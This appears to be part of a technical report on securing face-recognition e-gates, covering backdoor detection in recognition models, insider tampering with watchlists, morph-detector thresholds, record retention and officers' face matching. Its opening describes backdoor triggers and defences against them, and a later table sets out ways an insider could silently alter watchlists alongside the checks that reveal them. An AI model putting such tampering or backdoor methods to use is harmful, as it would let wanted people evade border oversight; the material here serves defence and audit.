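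Detection has worked best on small digital triggers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that calculates, for each person a model is trained to recognise, the smallest image change that would make the model identify everybody as that person. If one person needs a far smaller change than the rest, the program reports a trigger. The program found the triggers planted in several test models, including face models. But Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with everyday objects as triggers and found four leading defences ineffective.

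The program in *Neural Cleanse* also needs a fixed list of people, whereas a checkpoint's matcher compares templates of people it has never seen before. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification Tasks*. They used a second, independently trained model and a simple conversion from one model's templates to the other's. With templates *a* and *b* of the same picture and a conversion matrix *W*, the check is

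agreement = cos(W a, b)

An ordinary face might give 0.8, while a face with the trigger might give 0.1 because only one of the models has learned to react to it. The researchers report that the method can work even when both models contain a backdoor. It suits agencies because it does not require the supplier's training data, but it needs access to templates from both models, which a contract may not allow. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiments do not measure how many commercial matchers contain a backdoor.

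### Altered watchlists and templates

An insider can get much the same result by editing a database. If he replaces a wanted person's template with a stranger's, the system still recognises everyone else on the list, and its error rates and record count stay the same. Deleting the record would be only slightly riskier. The Emirates' iris watchlist grew by about 700 records a day, so nobody would notice one missing record.

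Each kind of change calls for a different check.

| Change | Why ordinary figures miss it | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted record | The total changes every day anyway | Comparing the checkpoint's list with the police's original, record by record |
| Replaced template | The number of records stays the same | Making a new template from the stored photograph and comparing the two |
| Added or replaced face in a traveller gallery | The accomplice matches like any enrolled traveller | Comparing the stored face with the passport photograph |
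| Narrower search range | Fewer matches may look like a quiet week | Searching for test records that should always match |

The second check takes especially little effort. The same software should produce the same template from the same photograph, so a mismatch needs an explanation. An attacker who replaced both the photograph and the template would pass this check but fail a comparison with the police's original.

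Test records can show whether somebody has removed part of a watchlist from the search. For example, an operator could add 20 staff members to the watchlist, spread across its sections, and search for all of them every morning. If somebody removed a random tenth of the list from the search, there would be an 88% chance that at least one staff member would fail to match. The test would almost certainly miss the deletion of a single wanted person.

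### The operator's routine

The operator should compare the hashes of the installed software with approved values at least once a week and after every update or maintenance visit. The comparison should cover the model file and the settings as well as the program, since someone could change a threshold without altering the program. A tampered program could report a false hash, so the check should run from separate, trusted equipment, using approved values that arrived by a different route from the software. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the files since approval, but it does not reveal a trigger that was already in the model when the supplier delivered it.

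Replaying a fixed set of reference image pairs tests how the software behaves. Between updates, every score should stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences, and any larger difference means that something in the system has changed. An update will change the scores, so the operator has to compare error rates instead. Photographs of 1,000 people give 499,500 pairs of different people. If the false match rate rose from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, as in the earlier example of an update, about 250 of those pairs would falsely match instead of 5. The operator would then need a new threshold before reopening the gates.

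The set should also contain same-person pairs, to show whether the new model rejects more honest travellers, and pictures of covered faces, masks, prints and morphs, to show whether an update has removed a safeguard. The supplier should not have a copy, because it could tune the software to these pictures. Any connection that lets staff feed stored pictures into a gate also gives attackers a way to inject images. Running the set on an identical test machine is safer, as is disabling the connection afterwards and logging each use.

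Every change to a threshold or database needs a log entry with the old and new values, the time, the reason and the names of those who made and approved it. The gate's administrators should not be able to edit the log, so the system should immediately copy each entry to a server that another department runs. A program can compare the live thresholds with the last approved entry every night to catch unlogged changes, which matter most.

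Two people should have to approve such changes, each from their own account. If one employee in 100 would abuse the access, the chance that two independently chosen employees would both abuse it is one in 10,000. The risk is higher when colleagues share a password or sign whatever the other sends, so the second person should come from a different team and see exactly what will change.

If every change needed a second approval, the Emirates' 700 daily watchlist additions alone would take nearly 12 hours of work a day, at one minute each. A watchlist operator can instead approve routine additions in batches and reserve individual approval for deletions, replaced templates and changes to the search range, which are the changes that would let a wanted person through. In an emergency, such as a dangerous queue at night, one person might be allowed to loosen a gate's threshold, provided that the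 old value returns automatically after a few hours and a second person reviews the crossings the next day.

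## Setting alarm thresholds and searching the records for missed attacks

Once an agency knows that nobody has tampered with its detector, it has to decide how suspicious a picture must look to trigger an alarm. The right threshold depends on how much time staff have to handle alarms and on the unknown number of travellers who are attackers.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 20,000 travellers a day use an airport's e-gates and two of them carry passports with morphed photos. Suppose also that the gates' differential detector matches the leading one that Biometric Update described, catching 72% of morphs and wrongly flagging 1% of honest travellers.

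True alarms: 2 × 0.72 = 1.4 a day

False alarms: 19,998 × 0.01 = about 200 a day

Only about one alarm in 140 is for an actual morph. An officer who handles 20 alarms a day would see a morph about once every seven working days, and might have stopped expecting one by then.

The calculation works for any detector:

share of alarms that are right = d p / (d p + f (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the prevalence, the share of travellers who are attackers. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) uses the same formula for attacks on industrial computer networks. Attacks made up a third of the traffic in one of its test collections, whereas real traffic on such networks is almost always harmless. Laboratory tests of morph detectors can mislead buyers in the same way. In a test with equal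 numbers of morphs and genuine photographs, 98.6% of this detector's alarms would be right.

The two morphs a day are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Morphs among 20,000 travellers | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one every five days) | 0.14 | 200 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 200 | 1 in 140 |
| 20 | 14 | 200 | 1 in 15 |
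| 200 | 144 | 198 | 2 in 5 |

Judging by American figures, two a day may be a high guess. Federal News Network reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had found more than 1,600 impostors among 223 million travellers, or one in about 139,000. Identity Week later reported 22,000 interceptions among 803 million travellers, or one in 36,500. It is unclear why the rate rose so much, but CBP may have begun to count other kinds of false identity. Even at the higher rate, the imaginary airport would intercept only about one impostor of any kind every two days, though neither figure includes the people CBP missed.

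Face matching has the same problem with rare attackers. According to HSToday, a US inspector general found that CBP officers sent about 23,000 travellers to secondary inspection between May 2019 and September 2021 because their faces did not match their documents. HSToday also reports that CBP identified 39 impostors using face biometrics. If both counts cover the same period, officers identified about one impostor for every 590 referrals.

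A higher detection rate would barely improve these odds. Even if the detector at the imaginary airport caught every morph, only one alarm in 101 would be right. But if it still caught 72% of morphs and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest travellers, one alarm in 15 would be right.

An agency can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer people. Suppose that 60% of the travellers carry passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision (live enrolment). Exempting them leaves 8,000 people to check and about 80 false alarms a day. If neither morph is in the exempt group, one alarm in 57 is correct.

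If one of the two morphs is in the exempt group, the agency loses half its detections. This could easily happen, since even in Germany only about half of the photographs in August 2025 came from on-site capture devices. People who sell morphed passports would also have a reason to find out which countries' passports the gates do not check.

### High and low thresholds

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to the risk of an attack and the work that alarms create. A high threshold, at which the detector flags only the most suspicious pictures, suits an agency that expects few morphs. In one of their examples, a passport office limits false alarms to the number its reviewers can handle. An office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff for 50 reviews could allow a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.5%.

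The office would miss more morphs at that setting, but it would still be better off than with no detector. In 2020, when detectors were much worse, Ngan and colleagues argued that even a program that missed most morphs would be useful if it raised no false alarms.

A low threshold suits remote enrolment, where applicants photograph themselves and the risk is higher. The agency can ask anyone the detector flags to come to an office for a new photograph. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 500 of every 10,000 honest applicants would make an unnecessary trip. Ngan and Grother assume that these offices are easy to reach, which may be true in a city but not in a remote region.

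As the threshold falls, each additional detection brings more false alarms. According to secunet's advertised figures, accepting about 4% false alarms instead of 1% would raise detection from 82% to 94%. At the imaginary airport, the more sensitive setting would catch another 0.24 morphs a day and raise another 600 false alarms. That is 2,500 false alarms for each additional morph, which would take more than 400 hours to check at ten minutes each.

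Experts consider error rates of about 2% for both missed attacks and false alarms good enough for operational use against low-quality morphs, according to Biometric Update's account of a workshop on live enrolment. At this airport, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean 400 false alarms a day. That target makes more sense for a passport office, which has days to examine each photograph, than for a gate where travelers are waiting in line.

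E-gates already turn away some honest travellers whose faces do not match their passports well enough, and a morph detector adds to that number. If the matcher wrongly rejects 3% of honest travellers and the morph detector flags 1% of the rest, nearly 4% will need an officer. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might make face matching slightly less strict to compensate. To keep the total at 3%, the matcher could wrongly reject only about 2%.

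They acknowledge that weakening the matcher to accommodate a morph detector may let in more impostors. At most gates, that risk outweighs the benefit. Someone who borrows a lookalike's passport carries an unaltered photograph, which a morph detector is not designed to flag, so the matcher is the main defence against that person.

Looser matching also helps people who use morphs. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, tested a small open model on 2,175 morphs. At a similarity threshold of 0.64, 14% of the morphs matched the person they resembled less. The share rose to 41% at a threshold of 0.57 and 73% at 0.49. (The paper also gives 2.5% at 0.63, which does not fit the other results and is probably a mistake.)

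Suppose an agency added the 72% detector to a gate and lowered the gate's match threshold from 0.64 to 0.49. If the two checks failed independently, about 20% of these less similar users would get through (73% × 28%), compared with 14% before the changes. Ngan and Grother have a much smaller threshold change in mind, but the example shows why an agency should measure the combined effect before loosening the threshold.

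Long queues can also create pressure to loosen matching. According to Oneindia's *Bin Laden can easily pass off as Winona Ryder* (2009), a leaked British memo said that trial e-gates at Manchester Airport flagged so many passengers that huge queues formed. Officials then recalibrated the gates to accept a likeness of only 30%, a level the memo called "unacceptable".

The Register (2009) quoted a newspaper's account of a test by Rob Jenkins, a face recognition researcher at Glasgow University. He set software from Sydney's airport to 30% and found that it could not tell Osama bin Laden from the actress Winona Ryder. The test is weak evidence about Manchester, since 30% may mean something different on another product's scale.

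In February 2011 the border agency switched off the Manchester gates after they had let through a couple who had swapped passports, as The Register's *Airport face-scanning robots switched off* (2011) reported. An immigration officer stopped the couple beyond the barrier. Nothing published shows that the earlier recalibration caused the error, though a log of thresholds and scores could have shown whether it did.

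### Running a detector silently

As NIST's Mei Ngan suggests, an agency can first run a detector in the background, without connecting it to the gate's doors. Reviewers can check the day's crossings in order, starting with the highest score, and stop when they run out of time, so a surge in alarms does not cause a queue.

Silent running quickly measures the detector's false-alarm rate at a particular site. A week at the imaginary airport would produce 140,000 crossings and about 1,400 alarms. Nearly all of these would be false, so the share of travellers flagged would nearly equal the false-alarm rate. With that many crossings, chance would shift the measured rate by only about 0.05 percentage points either way.

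However, the number of alarms cannot show how common morphs are. In 30 days the airport would expect about 6,000 false alarms, and that total would typically vary by 77 in either direction by chance. Sixty morphs would add only 43 alarms, too few to distinguish from that variation. The agency therefore has to investigate flagged cases to learn how common morphs are. If it confirmed ten morphs, it could estimate that about 14 had crossed, provided the detector catches 72% of the morphs people actually use at that airport.

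A second check can make the reviewers' work manageable. Ngan and Grother describe how a passport office could combine a database search, comparisons with the applicant's earlier photographs and both kinds of morph detector, and treat agreement among them as stronger evidence. If a second check cleared 95% of the airport's false alarms and kept 80% of the true ones, reviewers would receive about 10 false alarms and 1.2 true ones a day, so roughly one alarm in ten would be true. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to err on the same people, such as those with old passports.

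A search of the records finds an attacker only after they have entered the country. But the passport may remain valid for years, so once reviewers have good evidence of a morph, the agency can stop the next person who uses the passport and alert the country that issued it. The agency should not do this based on a score alone, because it would then stop about 140 honest people on their next trip for every real case.

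An agency that wants to stop some attackers immediately can use two thresholds. The higher one would send 0.1% of honest travellers, about 20 a day, to an officer, along with any morph that scored as high. Cases that scored above only the lower one would go to silent review. This seems the best arrangement for a busy gate, since officers see the strongest alarms while the traveller is still there.

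### Searches that a gate cannot make

An agency that keeps records of crossings can later compare thousands of them with one another and find attacks that looked normal at the gate, where the system had a few seconds to compare one face with one passport.

Suppose two men share a morphed passport, and one crosses in March and the other in June. Each matches the passport photograph, but their live pictures do not match each other. A nightly program can find them by comparing each new live picture with earlier ones recorded for the same passport. It needs no morph detector and can also expose borrowed passports. The agency can use a fairly strict threshold, because two recent pictures of the same person from similar gates usually match each other better than either matches an old passport photograph.

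If half of the 20,000 daily travellers had crossed before and one in 1,000 comparisons of honest travellers failed, the program would raise ten false alarms a day. It would miss the two men if only one of them ever used that country's gates. The EU's Entry/Exit System can make a similar check at the border because it compares travellers with stored reference images, as Apila describes. If the reference is a live picture of the first man, the second man should fail the check.

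An agency can look for people using several identities by searching its records for the same face under different names. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of faces, so one million stored faces make about 500 billion pairs. A false match rate of one in a million would produce 500,000 false matches, and a rate of one in a billion would produce 500. Many of the genuine matches would also be innocent, because people hold two nationalities, renew their passports or change their names when they marry.

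Starting from a known face is far more practical. When the police add someone to a watchlist or officers catch an impostor, the agency can search for that face among past crossings. Searching for ten new faces among a year's 7.3 million crossings takes 73 million comparisons, which would produce about seven false matches at a false match rate of one in ten million. A match could show that the person had already crossed under another name.

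Agencies can also run newer detectors on old images. With two morphs a day, the airport would have 730 morph crossings a year, and the 72% detector would miss about 204. A later detector that caught half of those would find 102, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 73,000 crossings by honest travelers. Reviewers would need a much higher threshold and could begin with passports that are still valid and had unusually low match scores.

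The new program has to rescore the old pictures, since scores from different versions may not be comparable. Ngan and Grother recommend the same precaution when the gate and secondary inspection may have different versions of a morph detector.

Staff should also look at crossings that no program has flagged. Australia's Department of Home Affairs does this for its visa app by sampling cases that nobody would normally review, both above and below its thresholds, according to Prince. A random sample is unlikely to contain a rare attack. If one crossing in 10,000 involved a morph, a sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. Sampling acceptances just above the match threshold should improve the odds, because morphs and lookalikes tend to score in that range.

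### Watching for unusual patterns

An operator can use routine figures to detect a group of attacks, or tampering, before anyone has identified an attacker. The operator should count the following events separately for each gate, shift and country of issue.

| Event | How attacks or tampering might change the count | Innocent causes of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance just above the match threshold | Rises if several people use morphs or lookalikes' passports | Many old passports, poor light, a new matcher |
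| Retry | Rises while attackers adjust their pose or an object | Sunlight, a faulty gate, many first-time users |
| Quality failure | Rises if people hide or blur their features | Dirty lenses, low sun, hats and scarves in winter |
| PAD alarm | Rises with crude disguises; falls to nearly zero if somebody disables PAD | A software update, a change in lighting |

A control limit helps the operator decide when a change is too large to be ordinary chance. Suppose that 2% of passages normally need a retry and that a gate handles 1,000 passages in a shift. The standard deviation measures the typical size of random variation:

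Expected retries: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

Standard deviation: √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4

Upper limit: 20 + 3 × 4.4 = about 33

More than 33 retries in a shift is therefore more than three standard deviations above the mean and deserves an explanation. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about one shift in 400. An operator with 290 gates and three shifts a day would get about two warnings a day by chance from retry counts alone, so it makes sense to investigate first the warnings that repeat or that coincide with changes in other figures.

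The real variation will probably be greater than the formula predicts, because passages are not independent. For example, a school party of 35 children may cause a burst of retries within ten minutes. The operator should check the calculated limit against several months of ordinary shifts and widen it if it is too narrow.

A control limit will not reveal a single careful attacker, because someone who needed three retries would raise the expected count only from 20 to 23. If the retry rate doubled to 4%, the count would pass the limit in about 85% of shifts, but if the rate rose to 3%, it would do so in only about a quarter of them.

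Breaking the figures down makes small groups of attacks easier to detect. Suppose 2,000 crossings a month involve passports from one country and 1% of them, or 20, normally score just above the match threshold. Fifteen morphs would raise the count to about 35, just above the limit of 33. The same 15 would be too few to notice among the airport's 600,000 monthly crossings, where 6,000 such scores are expected.

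The operator should compare the figures for each country's passports with past figures for the same country. A recognition model may give lower scores to people from some countries, and comparing them with the airport's average would repeatedly cast suspicion on honest travellers. Even a real change in a country's figures may have a harmless cause, such as a new passport design or higher-resolution photographs.

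The timing and location of a change often point to its cause. Sunlight affects the gates near a window at the same time each day, while an update affects every gate that received it, starting at the same moment. A dirty lens affects one gate until somebody cleans it. If retries rise at several gates but only for recently issued passports from one country, an attack becomes more plausible, and reviewers should look at the pictures.

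The figures that Britain's border managers lost in 2021 would have helped with this because they included transaction counts for each gate. Neal recommended collecting data good enough to reveal faults at individual gates and trends in the reasons for referrals. The gates at Stansted failed four times in two hours during his inspectors' visit, so an ordinary fault could easily cause a jump in retries.

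### How long to keep images and scores

An agency can search retrospectively only if it still has the pictures. Suppose the second user of a morphed passport crosses at a random time in the year after the first. If the agency keeps pictures for six months, it has a 50% chance of being able to compare the two faces. The chance is 8% if it keeps them for 30 days and about 0.1% if it keeps them for 12 hours.

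In 2018, CBP's policy was to delete photographs of US citizens within 12 hours (Fortune, 2018). The rule protects citizens' privacy, but if an impostor crosses on a borrowed US passport and the system accepts the match, CBP will treat the photograph as a citizen's and delete it before anyone has reason to look at it again.

Federal News Network reports that CBP and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers, promote face recognition as safer and more convenient and promise to protect privacy. Critics object that storing everyone's face treats all travellers as possible suspects, that agencies may later use the pictures for other purposes, and that nobody can replace their face after a leak. The German activist's morphed passport was a protest against such storage.

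In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than their purpose requires. Abdullah Elbi, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, said morph detection tools must comply with both this regulation and the EU's AI Act, according to Biometric Update. He did not consider the tools of the EU research project iMARS high-risk under the law, but he advised developers to meet the standards for high-risk systems anyway, because changing a finished system is expensive. He also said meaningful human oversight was important.

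Agencies need some real data to set thresholds properly. Apila tested computer-generated faces, which avoid many of the privacy problems of real ones. Two collections of these faces gave thresholds of 0.49 and 0.64 for the same target false match rate of 0.1%. The stricter threshold wrongly rejected 28% of genuine pairs in real photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. Apila therefore recommends generated faces for development and early calibration, and real data from the place of use for the final check.

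An agency can check error rates and calculate control limits without keeping a permanent archive of faces. It can compare the day's pictures with one another, record the scores without names or passport numbers, and then delete the pictures. It will need new scores when it changes its matcher.

Detectors can also learn from pictures that an agency does not keep. Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia described a method in which each site trains the detector on new pictures and deletes them before sharing the updated model, according to Biometric Update. This would help future detectors, but investigators could not search the deleted pictures for a morph that had already got through.

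Keeping templates instead of pictures limits later searches for missed attacks. Templates still allow searches for the same face, but a new morph detector usually needs the original pictures, and a new matcher cannot use the old templates. Templates also remain sensitive, because anyone with the right software can use them to recognise people.

Long retention is easiest to justify for pictures from confirmed attacks and crossings still under investigation, because those pictures are evidence, and hardest to justify for the millions of unremarkable crossings. A reasonable policy would keep ordinary pictures for a fixed period of a few months, flagged pictures until reviewers have cleared or confirmed them, and anonymous scores for years. The agency should count how many attacks its searches find in pictures of different ages. If a year of searches finds nothing in pictures more than three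 months old, the agency will have difficulty justifying keeping ordinary pictures longer than that.

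## What officers can see and what they should do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody can check whether it is right. Usually an officer has to do this by comparing a passport photograph with the live traveller in a few minutes. Experiments show that comparing strangers' faces is hard, even for people who do it for a living. People tend to assume it is easy because they can recognise friends in almost any picture.

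### Passport officers and students

*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. For each decision, an officer had ten seconds to compare a student standing at the officer's desk with a photograph on a laptop. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Real fraud is probably harder to spot, because the genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old and the researchers picked each lookalike from a group of 17 people, whereas an impostor can search for a much closer likeness.

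In a later test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs. The officers took much longer but were no more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, officers averaged 79%, against 81% for the general population. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. This may be because officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, as White and colleagues point out.

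Not every study agrees. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites German research in which passport officers outperformed novices, although officers with longer service did worse. It also describes an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth were. Impostors are far rarer at a border, so officers on an ordinary shift may miss more than 14% of them.

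None of these tests used realistic masks, which require officers to judge whether a face is real skin as well as whether it looks like the photograph.

### Spotting morphs

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 volunteers to act as passport inspectors without telling them about morphs. The volunteers accepted 68% of equal blends of two faces as matches, compared with 8% of photographs of a different person. Another 42 volunteers, who first read a short explanation of morphing and could also answer "morph", accepted 21% of the equal blends.

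Biometric Update, in its account of a May 2026 talk by Robertson, reported that such a briefing improved results by only 10%. This figure does not match the 2017 paper, so the article may refer to another study or have the number wrong.

*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) reports that training also helped in a test of 80 people. Detection rose from 50% to 71% in a group given written tips, and from 45% to 79% in a group that also practised with feedback. But the morphs were crude. The software had left ghostly outlines of a second face, and both groups had been told to look for them.

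In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) retouched their morphs to remove such flaws, as a careful criminal would. Tips and practice then did not significantly improve volunteers' ability to spot the morphs. When asked which of two photographs was a morph, volunteers were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The same team also ran a live test with 1,410 people on a university campus. A student showed each person a photograph and asked whether it was of them. People said yes to 83% of genuine photographs, 49% of morphs and 16% of photographs of somebody else. Of the 470 people who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like digital editing before the researchers explained morphing. After the explanation, people correctly identified 64% of the morphs, but they also mistook 36% of the genuine photographs for morphs. Officers with that false-alarm rate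 would suspect 7,200 of every 20,000 honest travellers.

Professionals do somewhat better than students but still make many mistakes. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues tested 469 professionals, mostly government employees, and 103 students on 400 pairs of photographs (*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, 2022). Each pair contained a trusted picture and one that might be a morph. Each score in the table is the average of the share of morphs detected and the share of genuine photographs cleared, so guessing would score 50%.

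| Group | People | Accuracy with two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 103 | 56.9% |
| Passport, visa and identity case handlers | 150 | 63.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% |
| Face-comparison specialists | 44 | 72.6% |

Border guards scored 55.2% when they saw only the suspect photograph, so an officer should never dismiss a morph alarm just because the passport photograph looks normal. It is better to collect new evidence, such as another live picture or a fingerprint.

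### Selecting and training officers

Accuracy varies much more between individuals than between professions. In the Sydney tests, some officers made no mistakes and others scored below 70%. Godage and colleagues tested 44 face-comparison specialists on morphs; 12 scored above 90%, but the lowest scored 24%. White and colleagues therefore favour selecting staff for ability, which they expect to improve security immediately.

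According to Biometric Update, Robertson would put super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, at the front of the line. They would be more useful at the secondary desk, because a few of them could not look at 20,000 travellers a day but could examine most of the 200 whom a detector flags.

An agency should select officers for morph detection by testing them on morphs. In the 2017 experiment, some people who matched ordinary faces perfectly were very poor at detecting morphs, and the link between the two abilities was too weak to be statistically significant. A good score on a standard face-matching test is therefore a reason to give someone a morph test, but the agency still needs the morph test to make its selection.

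The case for training is less clear. Godage and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and how long people had trained in face comparison or document examination. Accuracy did rise during the experiment, from about 58% on the first hundred pairs to 69% on the last. Participants saw their scores along the way, so they may have learned from the feedback. But the pictures came from only 48 people, so participants may instead have become familiar with the faces.

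Ngan and Grother direct agencies to a course on detecting morphs that the Norwegian ID Centre offers to governments, but report no results for it. Agencies that send staff should test them with retouched morphs before and after the course, using new faces each time. If scores do not improve, the course may still have taught staff how to investigate an alarm, which matters more than spotting a morph by eye.

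### How the machine's answer sways people

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the screen of an e-gate operator. Thirty students judged 210 pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore every label. Wrong labels still reduced accuracy from 81% to 72% on matching pairs and from 69% to 61% on mismatched ones. The second drop is less certain because each student saw only three mismatched pairs with a wrong label.

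*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found the same effect with 376 volunteers. People wrongly matched 19% of different-person pairs when there was no label, 25% when a label read "same person" and 17% when it read "different people". The effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the label to a computer or a human. A "same person" label made people accept a weaker likeness, but they could still tell faces apart as well as they could without it.

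People also reject good advice from algorithms. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes five earlier experiments in which an accurate algorithm improved people's decisions, but people using the algorithm still did worse than the algorithm alone. They overturned its correct answers and missed its errors. Time pressure makes people rely on the algorithm more, according to the title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), so a secondary desk should be out of sight of the queue.

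A good matcher's mistakes are also hard for people to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of images of different people whom commercial algorithms would wrongly match. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the pairs that would match only at loose thresholds, with false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They missed 21% of the pairs that would match at stricter thresholds, with false match rates between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

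A strict threshold is still safer. In ten million comparisons of strangers, a false match rate of one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would miss roughly 900. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce 100 false matches, and they would miss about 21. The share that people missed was also nearly twice as high for some algorithms as for others of similar accuracy, so a buyer should test its officers on the mistakes of the product it is considering.

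Watchlist searches can make the task even harder by returning a list of possible matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), untrained people made mistakes on more than half of such lists, and passport officers who used the software every day did no better.

### Combining the officer and the machine

An agency can choose what the officer sees and when. Mueller and colleagues had people judge 160 pairs of faces unaided, then judge each pair again after seeing the answer of a system that had made no mistakes on them. One group saw the system's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Nobody in either group was as accurate as the system. Everyone judged unaided first, so the experiment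 did not measure how much that order helps.

Another method is to keep the two judgements separate and let a computer average them. It first converts the machine's score *s* to the officer's rating scale:

converted score = lowest rating + (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating)

A machine score of 0.50 out of 1 becomes 3 on a scale from 1 (certainly different people) to 5 (certainly the same person). If the officer gives a 2, the average is 2.5, which leans slightly toward "different".

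Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested averaging a person's rating with the machine's, using 73 people from students to forensic examiners. They measured accuracy as the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging helped when the person's accuracy was no more than 0.092 below the machine's. A person with an accuracy of 0.855 could improve on a machine with 0.947, but most people below that level made the result worse. The limit will differ for other matchers, so an agency has to measure the limit for its own.

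| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officer checks a verdict on the screen | Fast | The verdict sways the officer |
| Officer sees the score and threshold | Shows which cases are close | The score can also sway the officer |
| Officer decides first, then sees the score | Preserves an independent opinion | Slower, and the officer may still change a correct answer |
| Computer averages both judgements | Uses both fully | A weak officer can spoil a good score |

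At a secondary desk, where there is time, the officer should record a decision before seeing the score. If the decision and the score disagree, a colleague who has seen neither should also compare the faces. The officer should also compare the faces before checking the name. In *Verifying unfamiliar identities* (2022), people who had just seen two matching names were more likely to say that two faces matched, even when the researchers told them not to rely on the names.

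### After a morph alarm

The following procedure adapts the steps that Ngan and Grother suggest when a differential detector raises an alarm at a border.

1. Take the traveller to secondary inspection and save the gate's picture.
2. Take a new picture in good, even light, with the traveller facing the camera.
3. Before looking at any scores, compare the passport photograph with the traveller. Look for missing scars and moles, differently shaped ears and traces of blending.
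4. Compare the passport photograph with both live pictures, and the live pictures with each other. Use the same software version for all three comparisons.
5. Run the morph detector again on the passport photograph with each live picture, and run a single-image detector if there is one.
6. If the passport holds fingerprints or irises and the equipment can read them, compare them with the traveller's.

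A morph may show a scar that belongs to the other person, or lack a mole that the traveller has. Neither mismatch proves an attack, because the traveller may have acquired a scar after the photograph was taken, covered a mole with make-up or had one removed.

A fingerprint match is strong evidence that the traveller is the person who applied for the passport. But it does not show that the photograph is unaltered, since the rightful holder of a morphed passport would also pass this check. If the photograph still looks suspicious, the officer should accept the traveller's identity and ask the issuing country to examine the photograph.

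Ngan and Grother expect the score to be lowest for the passport and gate pictures, higher for the passport and new pictures, and highest for the two live pictures. Suppose three travellers set off the same alarm. The last column gives the agency's own average score for honest travellers with passports of that age, followed by the standard deviation.

| Traveller | Age of passport | Passport and gate pictures | Passport and new pictures | Gate and new pictures | Usual score with a good picture |
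|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 year | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.72 (0.07) |
| Ben | 9 years | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.56 (0.08) |
| Carla | 1 year | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 (0.07) |

Carla's new picture matches her passport normally, so a poor gate picture probably caused the alarm. Ben's score is less than one standard deviation below the average for a nine-year-old passport, so ageing could easily explain it. Ana's is harder to explain:

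(0.72 − 0.50) / 0.07 = 3.1 standard deviations below average

If scores followed a bell curve, about one honest traveller in 1,000 would score that low. Such a score justifies further checks but not an accusation.

Ana then says she had jaw surgery eight months ago. The operation would not have changed her ears or the moles on her forehead, so the officer can compare those. A picture from a crossing before the operation would help even more. If that picture scores 0.73 against the passport photograph, the photograph is probably not a morph, since a morph would tend to score low against both of its users. The officer still has to establish that Ana is the person in the earlier picture, ideally with a fingerprint.

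If the checks leave real doubt, the issuing country can compare the passport photograph with older ones on file. A passport office with a suspicious application should keep the submitted photograph as evidence. It can also inspect the file's metadata, which sometimes includes the name of the editing program, although a careful attacker will have erased this.

### Lenses, pupils, masks and failed captures

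Other alarms call for the same approach, in which the officer removes the possible cause and repeats the check.

| Alarm | What the officer should do | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned contact lens | Ask the traveller to remove the lenses in private, then capture both eyes again | Cosmetic lenses, or lenses that hide an injured iris |
| Dilated pupil | Test the response to light, and repeat the search when any drops have worn off | Eye examination, medicine, injury |
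| Mask | Move to a private room, watch the eyelids and mouth as the traveller talks, look for edges at the neck, and use an infrared camera if there is one | Burns, skin grafts, a facial prosthesis, heavy make-up |
| Repeated capture failure | Clean the lens, correct the light and try another camera with an officer's help | Tremor, short stature, a wheelchair, a faulty gate |

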